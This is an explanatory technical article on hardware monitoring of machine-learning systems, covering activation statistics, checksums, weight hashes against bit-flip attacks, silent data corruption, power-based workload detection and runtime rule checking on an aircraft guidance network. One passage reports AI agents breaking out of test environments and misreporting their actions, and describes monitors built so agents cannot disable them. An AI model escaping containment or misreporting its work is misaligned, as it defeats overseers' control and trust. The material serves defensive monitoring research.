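# Hardware-assisted runtime monitoring of machine-learning systems: what can and cannot be measured in silicon

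## What a hardware monitor can see in a machine-learning system

Hardware-assisted runtime monitoring uses dedicated circuits to check a machine-learning system while it runs. A monitoring circuit may be inside the chip that does the computation, elsewhere on the same board, or on a separate card that carries the system's network traffic. It reads a value, such as a count of zeros, a power measurement or a network address, and raises an alarm when the value is outside the expected range. Researchers and chipmakers have proposed using such monitors to detect corrupted memory, unfamiliar or malicious inputs, and AI agents that exceed their permissions, and to verify compliance with rules on training large models.

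The *signal* is the quantity that the circuit measures. The *interpretation* is the claim about the system that someone takes the signal to support, for example that an image is an attack. A circuit may measure its signal perfectly while the interpretation is wrong, and most disputes over hardware monitors are about whether the signal supports the interpretation.

### How a neural network runs on a chip

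A neural network calculates in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and adds up the products. Many networks then change negative totals to zero and leave positive ones as they are. The results are the layer's activations, which become the next layer's input. Suppose a layer receives the numbers 2 and 1 and has four units, with the weight pairs (−1, 1), (1, 1), (0, −2) and (3, −1). The totals are −1, 3, −2 and 5, so the activations are 0, 3, 0 and 5.

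Real layers do the same with thousands of units at once. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep learning model as in effect a series of matrix multiplications. An accelerator is a chip built to do these quickly. *How to Think About TPUs*, from the same textbook, describes a fairly simple example, Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). The weights are stored in a large memory beside the processor core. The chip copies them in chunks, together with the current activations, into a smaller and faster memory, and from there into a grid of multipliers, 128 by 128 on most TPU versions. Each cell of the grid multiplies a weight by an activation, adds the sum arriving from its neighbour and passes the total on. The chip sends finished results back to memory while it loads the next chunk. A separate vector unit handles operations on single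 numbers, such as picking the larger of two. One link connects the chip to an ordinary host computer, and others connect it to neighbouring chips.

The speeds of these paths largely determine where a monitor can be placed. In one of the textbook's exercises, 32 TPUs share a language model of 200 billion weights, and each chip reads 12.5 gigabytes of weights for every step of text generation, which takes about 10 milliseconds. A circuit beside the path can inspect every weight as it passes without adding traffic. Software on the host computer would have to pull the same weights through a link that carries 16 gigabytes a second, which would take about 0.8 seconds, nearly eighty times as long.

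### Where a monitor can tap

A tap point is the place where the monitor reads its signal. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) group external monitors by whether they read a network's input, internal values or output. Input monitors need no knowledge of the network, so they are easy to build but poor at anticipating its specific mistakes. Internal values carry the most information, but they are numerous, and the survey found no agreement on which layer to read. The output is easy to read and closest to the decision, but most of the detail has been lost by that point. Some designs combine all three. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026), a monitor for small devices, takes two statistics from the input, three from inner layers and three from the output.

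Hardware adds places that lie outside the calculation proper.

| Tap point | Typical signal | What the signal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weight memory | Hash of the stored weights | The inputs, and whether a change does any harm |
| Datapath | Sum, zero count or maximum of activations | Which units produced which values |
| Network output | Top score, lead over the runner-up | How the network arrived at it |
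| On-chip bus | Transfer lengths, identifiers, priorities | Calculations inside each component |
| Power supply | Current or voltage over time | Individual numbers |
| Network link | Addresses, requests, messages | Calculations inside the model |

A bus is a set of shared wires over which the parts of a chip exchange data. In *IMS*, Foudhaili, Rencber and colleagues (2026) attached a passive monitor to a bus and trained a small neural network to recognise transfers that would block the bus. They built the system on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can rewire after manufacture. It used about 9% of the FPGA's logic tables.

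Power is a cruder signal, but measuring it requires no access to the network. *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (2023) describes UniGuard, a voltage sensor on the same FPGA board as the accelerator, which records how the supply voltage varies as the network runs. The sensor is small, though according to Sateesan and Dushku the classifier that reads its traces runs on another chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a current probe outside the chip to sample the power draw of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor, ten million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, they could tell with 97% accuracy whether the chip was training a model, running a finished one (inference) or doing something unrelated to AI. Most of the AI activity showed up at frequencies below about 20 kilohertz,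 so a much slower and cheaper sensor might do nearly as well.

### Why put the monitor in hardware

Software can compute most statistics of a network's inputs, activations and outputs, but one advantage of a hardware monitor is predictable timing. Sateesan and Dushku point out that a busy processor can delay a software monitor, whereas a circuit produces its result after a fixed number of clock cycles, whatever else the processor is doing. For a device that moves a robot arm or unlocks a door, that guarantee may matter more than a good average speed.

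The larger part of the case for hardware monitoring is that it separates the monitor from the software it watches. *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection*, a 2013 proposal to recognise malicious programs from the event counters built into processors, observed that attackers break into computers through bugs in the antivirus software itself. It proposed a detector that would run beneath the system software, out of the intruder's reach. The argument has returned with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In September, after several laboratories had reported that agents broke out of their test environments and in some cases misreported what they had done, NVIDIA (2026) called for controls independent of the agent. It compared the problem to that of web browsers, which became safe once they stopped trusting the code in web pages. A month later NVIDIA (2026)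 described Sentry, a monitor that runs on a separate chip and sits on the agent's only path to its model, so that the agent cannot alter the monitor or switch it off. NVIDIA sells the chip, but its reasoning is the same as the 2013 paper's.

Monitors differ in how much of their work they do in separate hardware. In the TERMon prototype, an ordinary processor still computes the eight statistics in software, and separate logic only compares them with stored limits. An intruder who controlled that processor could send the circuit false numbers, an attack that Sateesan and Dushku explicitly exclude.

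Even complete separation does not ensure that the signal is informative. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) argued this against the 2013 proposal and its successors in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?* Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key, performs the same cryptographic operations as privacy software. The two differ in who holds the key, and counts of memory accesses or mispredicted branches cannot reveal that. Zhou and colleagues then hid file-encrypting code inside the text editor Notepad++ and tried six classifiers on it. Five never raised a correct alarm, and about half of the sixth's alarms were correct. Running the classifiers in tamper-proof silicon would not have improved these results.

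### What a circuit can measure in one pass

Activations arrive far too fast, and in far too great a number, for a small circuit to store them. The cheap signals are therefore those that a circuit can update as each number goes by, after which it discards the number. Sateesan and Dushku write the update as *s* ← *g*(*s*, *z*): the new content of a register *s* depends only on its old content and on the value *z* that has just arrived. For a sum, *g* adds *z*. For a count of zeros, it adds 1 when *z* is zero. For a maximum, it keeps whichever of *s* and *z* is larger. Applied to the four activations above, with all registers starting at zero, the rules give:

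| Activation arriving | Sum | Zeros | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

If a layer's four activations are 0, 0, 3 and 5, a monitor can store their sum, the number of zeros and the maximum in three registers. The sum is 8, so the mean is 2. Half the activations are zero, and the maximum is 5. Three registers are enough even for four million activations, provided they are wide enough to hold the total. A fourth register for the sum of squares would let the monitor compute the standard deviation. Comparing any of these results with a stored limit takes very little extra circuitry.

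Very different activations can leave identical values in the registers. The sequences 0, 3, 0, 5 and 5, 3, 0, 0 have the same mean, share of zeros and maximum, as do the ten other orderings of these values. The order matters to the network because each position belongs to a different unit and the next layer gives each its own weight. If those weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1, then 0, 3, 0, 5 adds up to −2, which becomes zero, while 5, 3, 0, 0 adds up to 8. With eight activations, the registers don't even determine which values are present, since 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 5 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 4, 4, 5 both have mean 2, half zeros and maximum 5. In a layer of thousands, an enormous number of different activations can match the same register values.

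A monitor can also compute a hash in one pass. A hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from a long run of data, and almost any change to the data, even reordering it, produces a different hash. A different hash shows that the data changed, but not by how much or whether the change did harm. Hashes are therefore useful for checking weights, which should stay the same from one run to the next, but of little use for activations, which change with every input.

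Other quantities require much more memory or computation. To find an exact median, the circuit must store the values or go over them several times. Computing the correlations between all pairs of units in a layer of 4,096 takes about 8.4 million running sums. Some of the detection methods that Ferreira and colleagues review run the network repeatedly on each input, or run several networks side by side, which multiplies the accelerator's own computation.

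Processors can count more than a hundred kinds of event, but Zhou and colleagues note that Intel's had only four registers to count them in and AMD's had six. Counting can also slow the work considerably on graphics processors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which relies on monitoring already built into the chip, cites an earlier system that read 24 detailed counters for each small program the processor ran. The overhead was 1,200 to 5,300%, so the work took between 13 and 54 times as long.

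### Unfamiliar inputs, attacks and false alarms

An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike the data on which the network was trained. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with no category for dogs. The network has no correct label for a dog crossing the road. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the network fail, for instance by painting black lines on a road so that the network identifies them as a lane.

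Neither term implies danger. Some unfamiliar inputs do no harm, and networks also fail on familiar ones. For example, the best image classifier in the survey got about 9% of ordinary test images wrong. Ferreira and colleagues therefore prefer to judge a monitor by the network errors it catches rather than the unfamiliar inputs it detects.

The *false-positive rate* is the share of normal cases that a monitor flags. If it flags 10 of 1,000 ordinary camera frames, the rate is 1%. The *detection rate* is the share of abnormal cases that it flags at a stated false-positive rate. If the same monitor, at the same setting, flags 700 of 1,000 corrupted frames, its detection rate is 70%. A detection rate is meaningful only alongside its false-positive rate, because a monitor that flags every frame has a detection rate of 100%. One common measure in the survey fixes the false-positive rate at 5%. On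 a camera that delivers 25 frames a second, that is 75 false alarms a minute, compared with 15 at a rate of 1%.

The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how common abnormal cases are. Zhou and colleagues predicted 264 false alarms on a fresh Windows 7 installation by multiplying its 1,323 programs by the share of alarms that were false, about 20%. They should have used the false-positive rate, which is the share of normal programs that trigger an alarm. For their best classifier, the published scores imply a rate of roughly 15%, or about 190 false alarms, which is still far too many for practical use.

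### Four questions for any monitor

1. Does the circuit measure the quantity correctly?
2. Does the quantity differ between the states that the monitor has to tell apart?
3. Does the difference persist in new conditions?
4. Does the quantity support the stated interpretation?

Measurements from hardware counters on ordinary processors have often been wrong. *Deterministic Performance Counter Work*, a research page on the counters in Intel and AMD chips, reports that a program written to contain an exact number of instructions may give a different count on each run, because interrupts arrive unpredictably and add to the total. Das, Werner and colleagues, in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*, add that the counters also include events from other programs on the same core, unless the operating system saves the counter values each time it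 switches between programs. A variation of 1 to 5% can be enough to make a detector that relies on small differences unreliable. Of the 41 security papers they examined, four acknowledged the problem. A register on an accelerator's datapath should be less affected, at least when only one network is running on the chip.

Whether the measured quantity differs between the relevant states depends on both the signal and the threat. One of the attacks in IMS requests a data transfer with a length code above 15. The monitor could read the forbidden number directly and caught every instance, though a single comparison would presumably have done the same. By contrast, when Sateesan and Dushku showed photographs of house numbers to a network trained on animals and vehicles, TERMon flagged only 13.6% of them at a false-positive rate of about 1%. It flagged 1.3% of the adversarial examples that had fooled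 the network by one simple method, hardly more than the rate for untouched images. The circuit reproduced the intended range check exactly on every input they compared, so it missed these images because their statistics were too similar to those of normal images.

New conditions are harder to test, because the experimenter has to decide what counts as new. Foudhaili and colleagues report 98.7% detection accuracy for IMS, but they trained and tested it on the same three kinds of attack. Zhou and colleagues compared classifiers on fresh recordings of familiar programs and then on programs absent from the training data. In a single trial, one classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, fell from 79% to 36%. Over a thousand trials, the score averaged 74% in both settings but varied more on unfamiliar programs, so a single test split is weak evidence either way.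 Gargiulo and Kulp went further in their power study, testing their classifier on models it had not encountered in training. They then disguised training runs as inference in four ways, each time leaving the disguise under test out of the detector's training. The detector still caught at least 99% of the training runs for three of the four disguises. These tests used one chip, whereas a data centre runs thousands at once.

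A signal can pass all these tests and still not support the claim people base on it. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that must not hit anyone. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the braking distance, which is almost the safety rule itself. A laser isn't enough for a self-driving car that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for another vehicle, because it measures only distance in both cases. Power readings pose a similar problem for enforcing limits on AI training. They may show that a chip is training a model, but not which model, for whom or with what data. Even to learn which code is loaded, an inspector would need something else, such as an attestation, a report signed with a key protected inside the chip.

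## Checksums and weight hashes: detecting that a computation or a model has changed

An integrity check supports a claim about an AI system more directly than a power reading or a count of zeros does. The monitor computes the same number in two ways, or at two times, and a difference means the calculation went wrong or the stored model changed. Engineers use checksums to test calculations as they run, and hashes or simpler signatures to test stored weights.

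### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Suppose that a matrix A holds activations and a matrix B holds weights. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the product C = AB is the sum of A*ᵢₖ*B*ₖⱼ* over all *k*. Adding up column *j* of the product gives

Σ*ᵢ* C*ᵢⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ₖ* A*ᵢₖ*B*ₖⱼ* = Σ*ₖ* (Σ*ᵢ* A*ᵢₖ*) B*ₖⱼ*.

The bracket on the right is the sum of column *k* of A, so the column sums of A, multiplied by B, must equal the column sums of AB. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) applies this form of the test to language models.

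Suppose A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The column sums of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying [4, 6] by B gives 4×5 + 6×7 = 62 and 4×6 + 6×8 = 72. The full product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and its columns also add up to [62, 72]. If a fault flips one bit of the 50 and turns it into 58, the columns add up to [62, 80], so the second column is wrong by 8.

Row sums work the same way. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and A times those sums gives 41 and 93, but the rows of the damaged product add up to 41 and 101. The error is in the second row and second column, and the chip can subtract 8 to repair it. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) finds the position from rows alone, using a second checksum that multiplies the columns by 1, 2, 3 and so on before adding them. In the example, the plain sum of the second row is off by 8 and the weighted sum by 16, so the error is in column 16 ÷ 8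 = 2. This works only if a row contains no more than one error.

The test takes little computation because it uses sums instead of whole matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and checking the result takes about 50 million operations. Moving the data also takes time. On the Ascend 910B, an AI chip from Huawei, Gao and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 12% for checked multiplication, against more than 200% for duplicating the work. *Not All Errors Are Equal* reduces the overhead further by protecting only selected layers, which recovered most of the accuracy lost to faults.

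Errors can cancel, however. If one flip turns the 22 into 18 and another turns the 50 into 54, the second column still adds up to 72. The row sums reveal both errors, but four errors at the corners of a rectangle can leave every row and column sum unchanged, as in the damaged product [[23, 18], [39, 54]].

### Rounding and the threshold

In whole-number arithmetic, the two sides of the checksum test agree exactly, so any difference is an error. Many networks use floating point, which stores a number as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that sets its digits. The bfloat16 format, common in AI training, has seven bits for the fraction, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. The two sides of the test add the same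 products in different orders, so their results can differ even when the chip is working correctly.

The monitor therefore needs a threshold below which it ignores differences. A classical rule sets this threshold from K*u*, where K is the number of terms in each sum and *u* is the relative rounding error of the format. The rule's derivation requires K*u* to be at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, K*u* is about 0.0005 in the usual 32-bit format but about 32 in bfloat16, which makes the rule useless for bfloat16.

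In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) measured the rounding differences instead of deriving a limit for them. Khosla ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications on an Nvidia T4 processor and extrapolated a threshold that a healthy chip should exceed only once in a million multiplications. Khosla then flipped single bits in finished products and ran the row-sum check on each.

| Flipped bit in bfloat16 | Detected |
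|---|---|
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper half of the exponent | 166 of 200 |
| Lower half of the exponent | 138 of 200 |
| Upper four bits of the fraction | 10 of 200 |
| Lower three bits of the fraction | 0 of 200 |

A flip in the lowest fraction bits changes a number by about 3% at most, which is too small to distinguish from the row's rounding error. Flipping two or four such bits at once made no difference. Khosla set a target of 90% for exponent flips before collecting data, and the check reached 76%.

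Two mistakes that Khosla corrected matter to anyone who builds such a circuit. First, an early version added all the row sums into one total before comparing, and it missed every sign flip. Second, some exponent flips produce an infinite or undefined result, and the program at first scored these as misses because its "greater than" comparison returned false for them.

Gao and colleagues calculate a new threshold for each pair of matrices from the maximum, minimum and mean of their rows, which a circuit can collect in one pass. They saw no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. In bfloat16 they detected every flip in the four highest exponent bits and between 0 and 20% of flips in the lowest exponent bit. Their detection rates are not directly comparable with Khosla's, because the two studies set their thresholds differently and mostly used matrices of different sizes. Gao's result looks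 better, although both studies flipped bits from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. A flip from 1 to 0 in the top exponent bit can be hard to detect because it shrinks a number to almost nothing, so the row sum changes only by the number's own size, which can disappear in the rounding.

Where a checksum is checked matters more than the formula it uses. Many accelerators add up products in a 32-bit format and round to 16 bits only when they write out the result. Gao and colleagues estimate that a check made before this rounding can detect errors about a thousand times smaller than one made afterward. *ReaLM* (2025) adds checksum circuits to a grid of multipliers. Many small errors hardly affect a language model's output, so the design deliberately tolerates more error and tries to avoid recomputing results in those cases.

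### Signatures of stored weights

A checksum on the calculation can miss a weight that changed in memory beforehand. If a bit flip turns the 8 in B into 0, multiplying the column sums of A by the damaged B gives [62, 24], which matches the column sums of the damaged product because both were computed with the same wrong weight. To detect the change, the monitor needs some record of the original B.

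Attackers can cause such changes on purpose. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) studied an attack that calculates which flips would do the most damage. Ten flips chosen this way cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from about 70% to 0.18%, while 100 random flips lowered a network's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The attack nearly always flipped the highest bit of an 8-bit weight, which changes the weight's value by 128, for example from 5 to −123.

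RADAR divides the weights into groups, adds up each group and keeps the two bits of the sum worth 128 and 256. The chip stores these two-bit signatures in protected memory and recomputes them whenever it loads weights. Suppose a group contains 5, −3, 20 and 10, with a sum of 32 and the signature 00. If the 5 becomes −123, the sum falls to −96 and the signature changes to 11. If the −3 then becomes 125, the sum returns to 32, the signature matches again and the check misses both changes. Li and colleagues made this weakness harder to exploit by building each group from weights that lie far apart and using a secret key to reverse the signs of some of them before adding.

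With groups of 512 weights, RADAR detected about 96% of bit flips on ResNet-18. The signatures took up 5.6 kilobytes, and checking them added 1.8% to the running time in a simulation. A standard error-detecting code would have needed 36.4 kilobytes and about five times as much extra time. When RADAR detects a change in a group, it sets all the weights in that group to zero, which brought accuracy back to about 61%. The two-bit signature covers the lower bits poorly, but an attacker restricted to the second-highest bit of each weight needed around 30 flips instead of 10 to do similar damage to a smaller network.

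*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) replaces the sum with a hash. The method uses a table of the numbers 0 to 255 in shuffled order. It combines each weight with the running hash, looks up the result in the table and takes the entry as the new running hash. A change to a single weight always changes the final hash. If several weights change, there is a 1 in 256 (0.4%) chance that the final hash still matches.

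HASHTAG hashes only the layers where a bit flip would do the most harm. In 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers, hashing one to five layers detected every attack, with no false alarms. The hashes and their tables needed at most 1.3 kilobytes, and the check took less than 1% of the running time. Javaheripi and Koushanfar also report that HASHTAG ran more than 170 times faster than RADAR, but they compared timings from their own board with timings from Li and colleagues' published simulation. The detection rate was measured only against an attack that targeted the most damaging bits, which tend to lie in the layers HASHTAG checks, and that did not try to avoid those layers.

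Later attacks targeted other parameters. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) points out that RADAR and HASHTAG protect the weights that earlier attacks targeted but not other stored parameters, such as the constants that a network adds to its sums.

Newer defences check more and can repair some of the damage. *Crossfire* (2025) computes a four-byte hash of every weight matrix. A changed matrix should match the original hash by chance only about once in four billion cases, but the hash takes more computation than RADAR's sums. Crossfire uses the hash to detect an attack and to confirm that a repair restored the original weights.

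In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) designed a circuit that checks weights as they enter a small grid of multipliers. It detects every single-bit flip, adds 0.41% to the chip area and causes no delay. They also hid an error-correcting code in the least important bits of the less sensitive layers. Even with 12% of the bits flipped in the sensitive layers, the repaired networks stayed within about one percentage point of their normal accuracy. These tests assumed that the layers carrying the code remained intact, but an attacker or a failing memory chip might also corrupt those layers.

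Besides its weights, a language model keeps a *KV cache* in memory, which holds intermediate results it computes while reading a prompt. A server may share parts of this cache among many requests that begin with the same text. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each shared block when the server stores it and again before reuse. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), this check detected all 120 injected bit flips without a false alarm. It misses flips that occur between the check and the use, though each of these affects only one batch of requests. Checking the model's answers instead would work poorly, because corrupted answers look like ordinary mistakes.

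### Clipping implausible activations

*Range restriction* needs neither a trusted copy nor a second calculation. The Ranger method records the smallest and largest activations that each protected part of a network produces on training data. While the network runs, Ranger replaces any activation outside this range with the nearest limit. If the upper limit is 45 and a fault turns an activation of 3 into a number with 36 zeros, the network continues with 45, which is still wrong but no longer swamps the other values in the next layer.

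Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how well out-of-range activations indicate wrong answers. They set the activation limits using 143,000 images, then flipped random sign and exponent bits in the weights of ResNet-50. When an activation left its range, the network misclassified the image in 98% of cases. When all activations stayed in range, a fault almost never changed the answer. This is because almost every harmful flip changed a weight's highest exponent bit from 0 to 1, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. That bit is usually 0 because trained weights are mostly close to zero.

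Range restriction is less informative for networks with 8-bit weights, where the worst bit flip moves a weight by half its range and the resulting activations may well look normal. An unusual image could also exceed the limits without any fault, so range restriction can detect implausible values but cannot show by itself that a fault caused them. BARE-AI, a more recent monitor, takes a similar approach and infers flipped bits from activation statistics.

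Ignoring changes that stay in range can be an advantage. Sateesan and Dushku object that integrity checks raise an alarm for every altered bit, including harmless flips. On a spacecraft, stopping to reload a model after each flip may disrupt operations more than the fault itself.

### Silent data corruption in data centres

Error-correcting codes in memory chips repair many flipped bits, but they do not check the processor's arithmetic. A defective processor can return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*.

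Published figures on how often silent data corruption occurs are scarce and come mostly from the companies concerned. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts the share of affected machines in Meta's fleet at about one in 1,000. These figures include only corruption that somebody noticed.

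Operators use stress tests to find faulty machines. Ma and colleagues describe a cloud company that also runs a small training job on each server and compares the output with results computed in advance. The company can test a server only while no customer is using it, and some servers passed at first but failed after months of service. A training run can therefore use a faulty server for a long time before anyone tests it.

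Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed these tests and paired each with a healthy server running the same training. The software always performed the operations in the same order, so any difference between the two came from the fault. On the worst server, almost 3% of the numbers from one part of the network were wrong. On another, fewer than one in ten billion were wrong, and three servers made no errors in this experiment.

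The usual warning sign in training is a jump in the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss curves on all 15 faulty servers matched the healthy one, even as the weights drifted apart. Models that they adapted to question-answering tasks on faulty servers mostly scored about as well as those from the healthy server. In one case, though, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model answered none of the test questions correctly, compared with 91% for the model from the healthy server.

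Ma and colleagues then added checksums to the matrix multiplications, using the 32-bit format because bfloat16 had caused false alarms on healthy servers. The checksums raised frequent alarms on one of the fifteen faulty servers and few or none on the others. Some errors were probably too small to exceed the threshold, and others may have occurred outside the multiplications. The extra work also slowed the processors, which may have suppressed defects that appear only under heavy load. Ma and colleagues did not establish how many errors occurred during this test, so the exact detection rate is unknown. The result is discouraging, and it is still the best available evidence on real faults.

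Experiments with artificial faults may overstate how well checksums detect real errors. Khosla and Gao and colleagues tested their checksums mainly with single-bit flips, but these made up a minority of the bit-flip errors in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in the logic gates of a graphics processor.

Detection also depends on the size of the corruption. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that recomputes part of the network's computation during training. On a small Llama model, it detected 43% of faults that altered ten numbers and 86% of those that altered 100,000. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free training steps on two models.

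After an alarm, TrainSDC repeats the training step before the model's weights change. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) also recomputes the latest step when an update looks harmful. Repeating a step works well for a passing fault, but a chip with a permanent defect may make the same mistake again. Ma and colleagues suggest using spare processors to repeat the work of each group of machines in turn and compare the results. Google did something similar for Gemini. The comparison needs no rounding threshold if both machines perform the operations in the same order. However, the method needs extra hardware and can miss an intermittent fault in a group it is not checking at the time.

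### What a matching hash leaves open

A model can pass an integrity check and still give wrong answers. In Li and colleagues' tests, the undamaged ResNet-18 misclassified about 30% of its images even though every signature matched. Correct arithmetic on the original weights reproduces any mistakes the network learned in training.

A matching hash also doesn't show that a model is safe. Javaheripi and Koushanfar take their reference hashes from a network they assume is benign. If someone had trained a backdoor into that network, so that a certain pattern in an image triggered a chosen answer, the hashes would include the backdoor and match on every check. Removing the backdoor would set off an alarm. A matching hash can link the running model to earlier tests of the same weights, but only those tests can provide evidence that the model was safe.

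## R2U2: checking timing rules on an aircraft guidance network

A network whose weights match their hashes can still steer an aircraft off a runway. To catch that, a monitor has to check what the network does against rules written beforehand. R2U2, the Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit, checks such rules while a system runs, including rules about how long a condition may last. Rozier and Schumann (2017) describe it in *R2U2* as a framework that runs either in hardware, such as an FPGA, or as software. One hardware version ran on the small FPGA in the knee joint of Robonaut2, a humanoid robot.

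Yuning He of NASA's Ames Research Center and Johann Schumann, a contractor there, paired R2U2 with a neural network that guides an unmanned aircraft along a runway's centreline. The two main accounts are He, Schumann and Yu (2022), *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, and He and Schumann (2024), *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*. A camera on the wing feeds the network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway's direction. A simple controller then steers the front wheel. All the experiments ran in the X-Plane flight simulator.

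### From a requirement to a formula

"Stay near the centreline" is too vague for a circuit to check. The circuit needs a precise rule, such as "the reported offset never exceeds 3 metres for five consecutive samples" (these numbers are illustrative).

Temporal logic adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". One of them is H, for "historically". If *p* stands for "the reported offset is more than 3 metres to either side", then H[0,4] *p* is true when *p* holds at the current sample and held at each of the four before it. The rule becomes

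¬H[0,4] *p*,

which must be true at every sample.

Several of the 28 rules in the 2024 study have this form. One forbids the aircraft from being near the runway's right edge while pointing further right for longer than a set time, such as ten seconds. Others require that the network's outputs neither freeze for long nor jump about, or that the camera work most of the time. He and Schumann tolerate short, infrequent violations because the monitor would otherwise raise too many false alarms, and because the controller smooths out brief errors.

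### From a formula to a circuit

The 3-metre rule needs one comparator and one counter. The comparator tests whether the offset exceeds 3 metres. If so, the counter goes up by one, to a maximum of five; otherwise, it resets to zero. The alarm is on while the counter is at five.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported offset (m) | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
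| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Alarm | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

A plain 3-metre limit would have raised the alarm at sample 2 and cancelled it at sample 4. The counter waits until sample 9.

We can easily prove that this circuit matches the formula. After every sample, the counter equals the length of the current run of offsets above 3 metres, capped at five. Both are zero at the start, and each update keeps them equal. So the counter is five exactly when the last five offsets all exceeded 3 metres, which is when H[0,4] *p* is true.

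R2U2 does the same job with a general engine instead of a separate counter for each rule. *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems* (Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, 2025) describes how it works. The first stage compares sensor readings with limits and outputs true or false. A compiler has already broken each rule's formula into a tree of small operations. Each operation reads the results of the ones below it from short queues, then writes its own result with a time stamp. Consecutive equal results share an entry, so "true up to sample 3, then false up to sample 7" takes two entries. Because the engine reads the rules as instructions, engineers can change a rule without building a new monitor.

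Rules about the future take longer to check. If the aircraft has to reach the end of the runway within five minutes, the monitor can report success as soon as the aircraft arrives but cannot report failure until the five minutes are up. Aurandt and colleagues rewrote some of R2U2's operators so that each returns a result as soon as the available samples determine it.

Software is fast enough for many uses. On a 48-megahertz microcontroller, checking 22 rules for a small satellite's power system took an average of 5.4 milliseconds per time step. The runway study sampled its signals once a second. It appears to have used the software version of R2U2, since He and Schumann mention an FPGA only as a possible way to take work off the flight computer. Its results are therefore better evidence about the rules than about the hardware.

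### How SYSAI sets the limits

The hard part of the 3-metre rule is choosing the 3 metres and the five samples. He and Schumann did this with SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI), which runs before the flight in the simulator, where the aircraft's true position is known.

SYSAI picks conditions, such as the starting offset, the starting heading and the time of day, and has the simulator taxi the aircraft down the runway. It adds the outcome to a statistical model that predicts how runs will go under other conditions. Then it picks the next conditions, giving priority to ones close to the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe runs, where another result is most useful. Each run takes about three minutes because the simulator works in real time, so avoiding uninformative runs saves a lot of time. Finally, SYSAI approximates the boundary by a simple shape such as an ellipse, which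 R2U2 can check with little computation during the flight.

In one experiment, He and colleagues varied the starting position and heading and counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within a given distance of the centreline. With a limit of 30 feet (about 9 metres), almost no runs succeeded, so a 3-metre rule would probably have raised an alarm on almost every run. About half succeeded at 40 feet, and all at 50. Runs that started to the left of the centreline went better than those that started to the right, which may reflect the training data, the position of the camera or the controller.

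The network was trained only on images taken at 9 in the morning, so its performance depended heavily on the time of day. Earlier images were darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that interfered with the network until the guidance effectively stopped working. He and Schumann therefore wrote a rule allowing the system to operate only between 9:00 and 14:30.

The researchers also placed a black square on the camera image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. In most places it did little harm, but near the horizon or close to the front wheel it could make the guidance fail. The study's design compares the spot's position with SYSAI's map of risky areas, because reacting to every spot would raise many needless alarms. A temporal rule then checks that the obstruction persists.

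### What happens after an alarm

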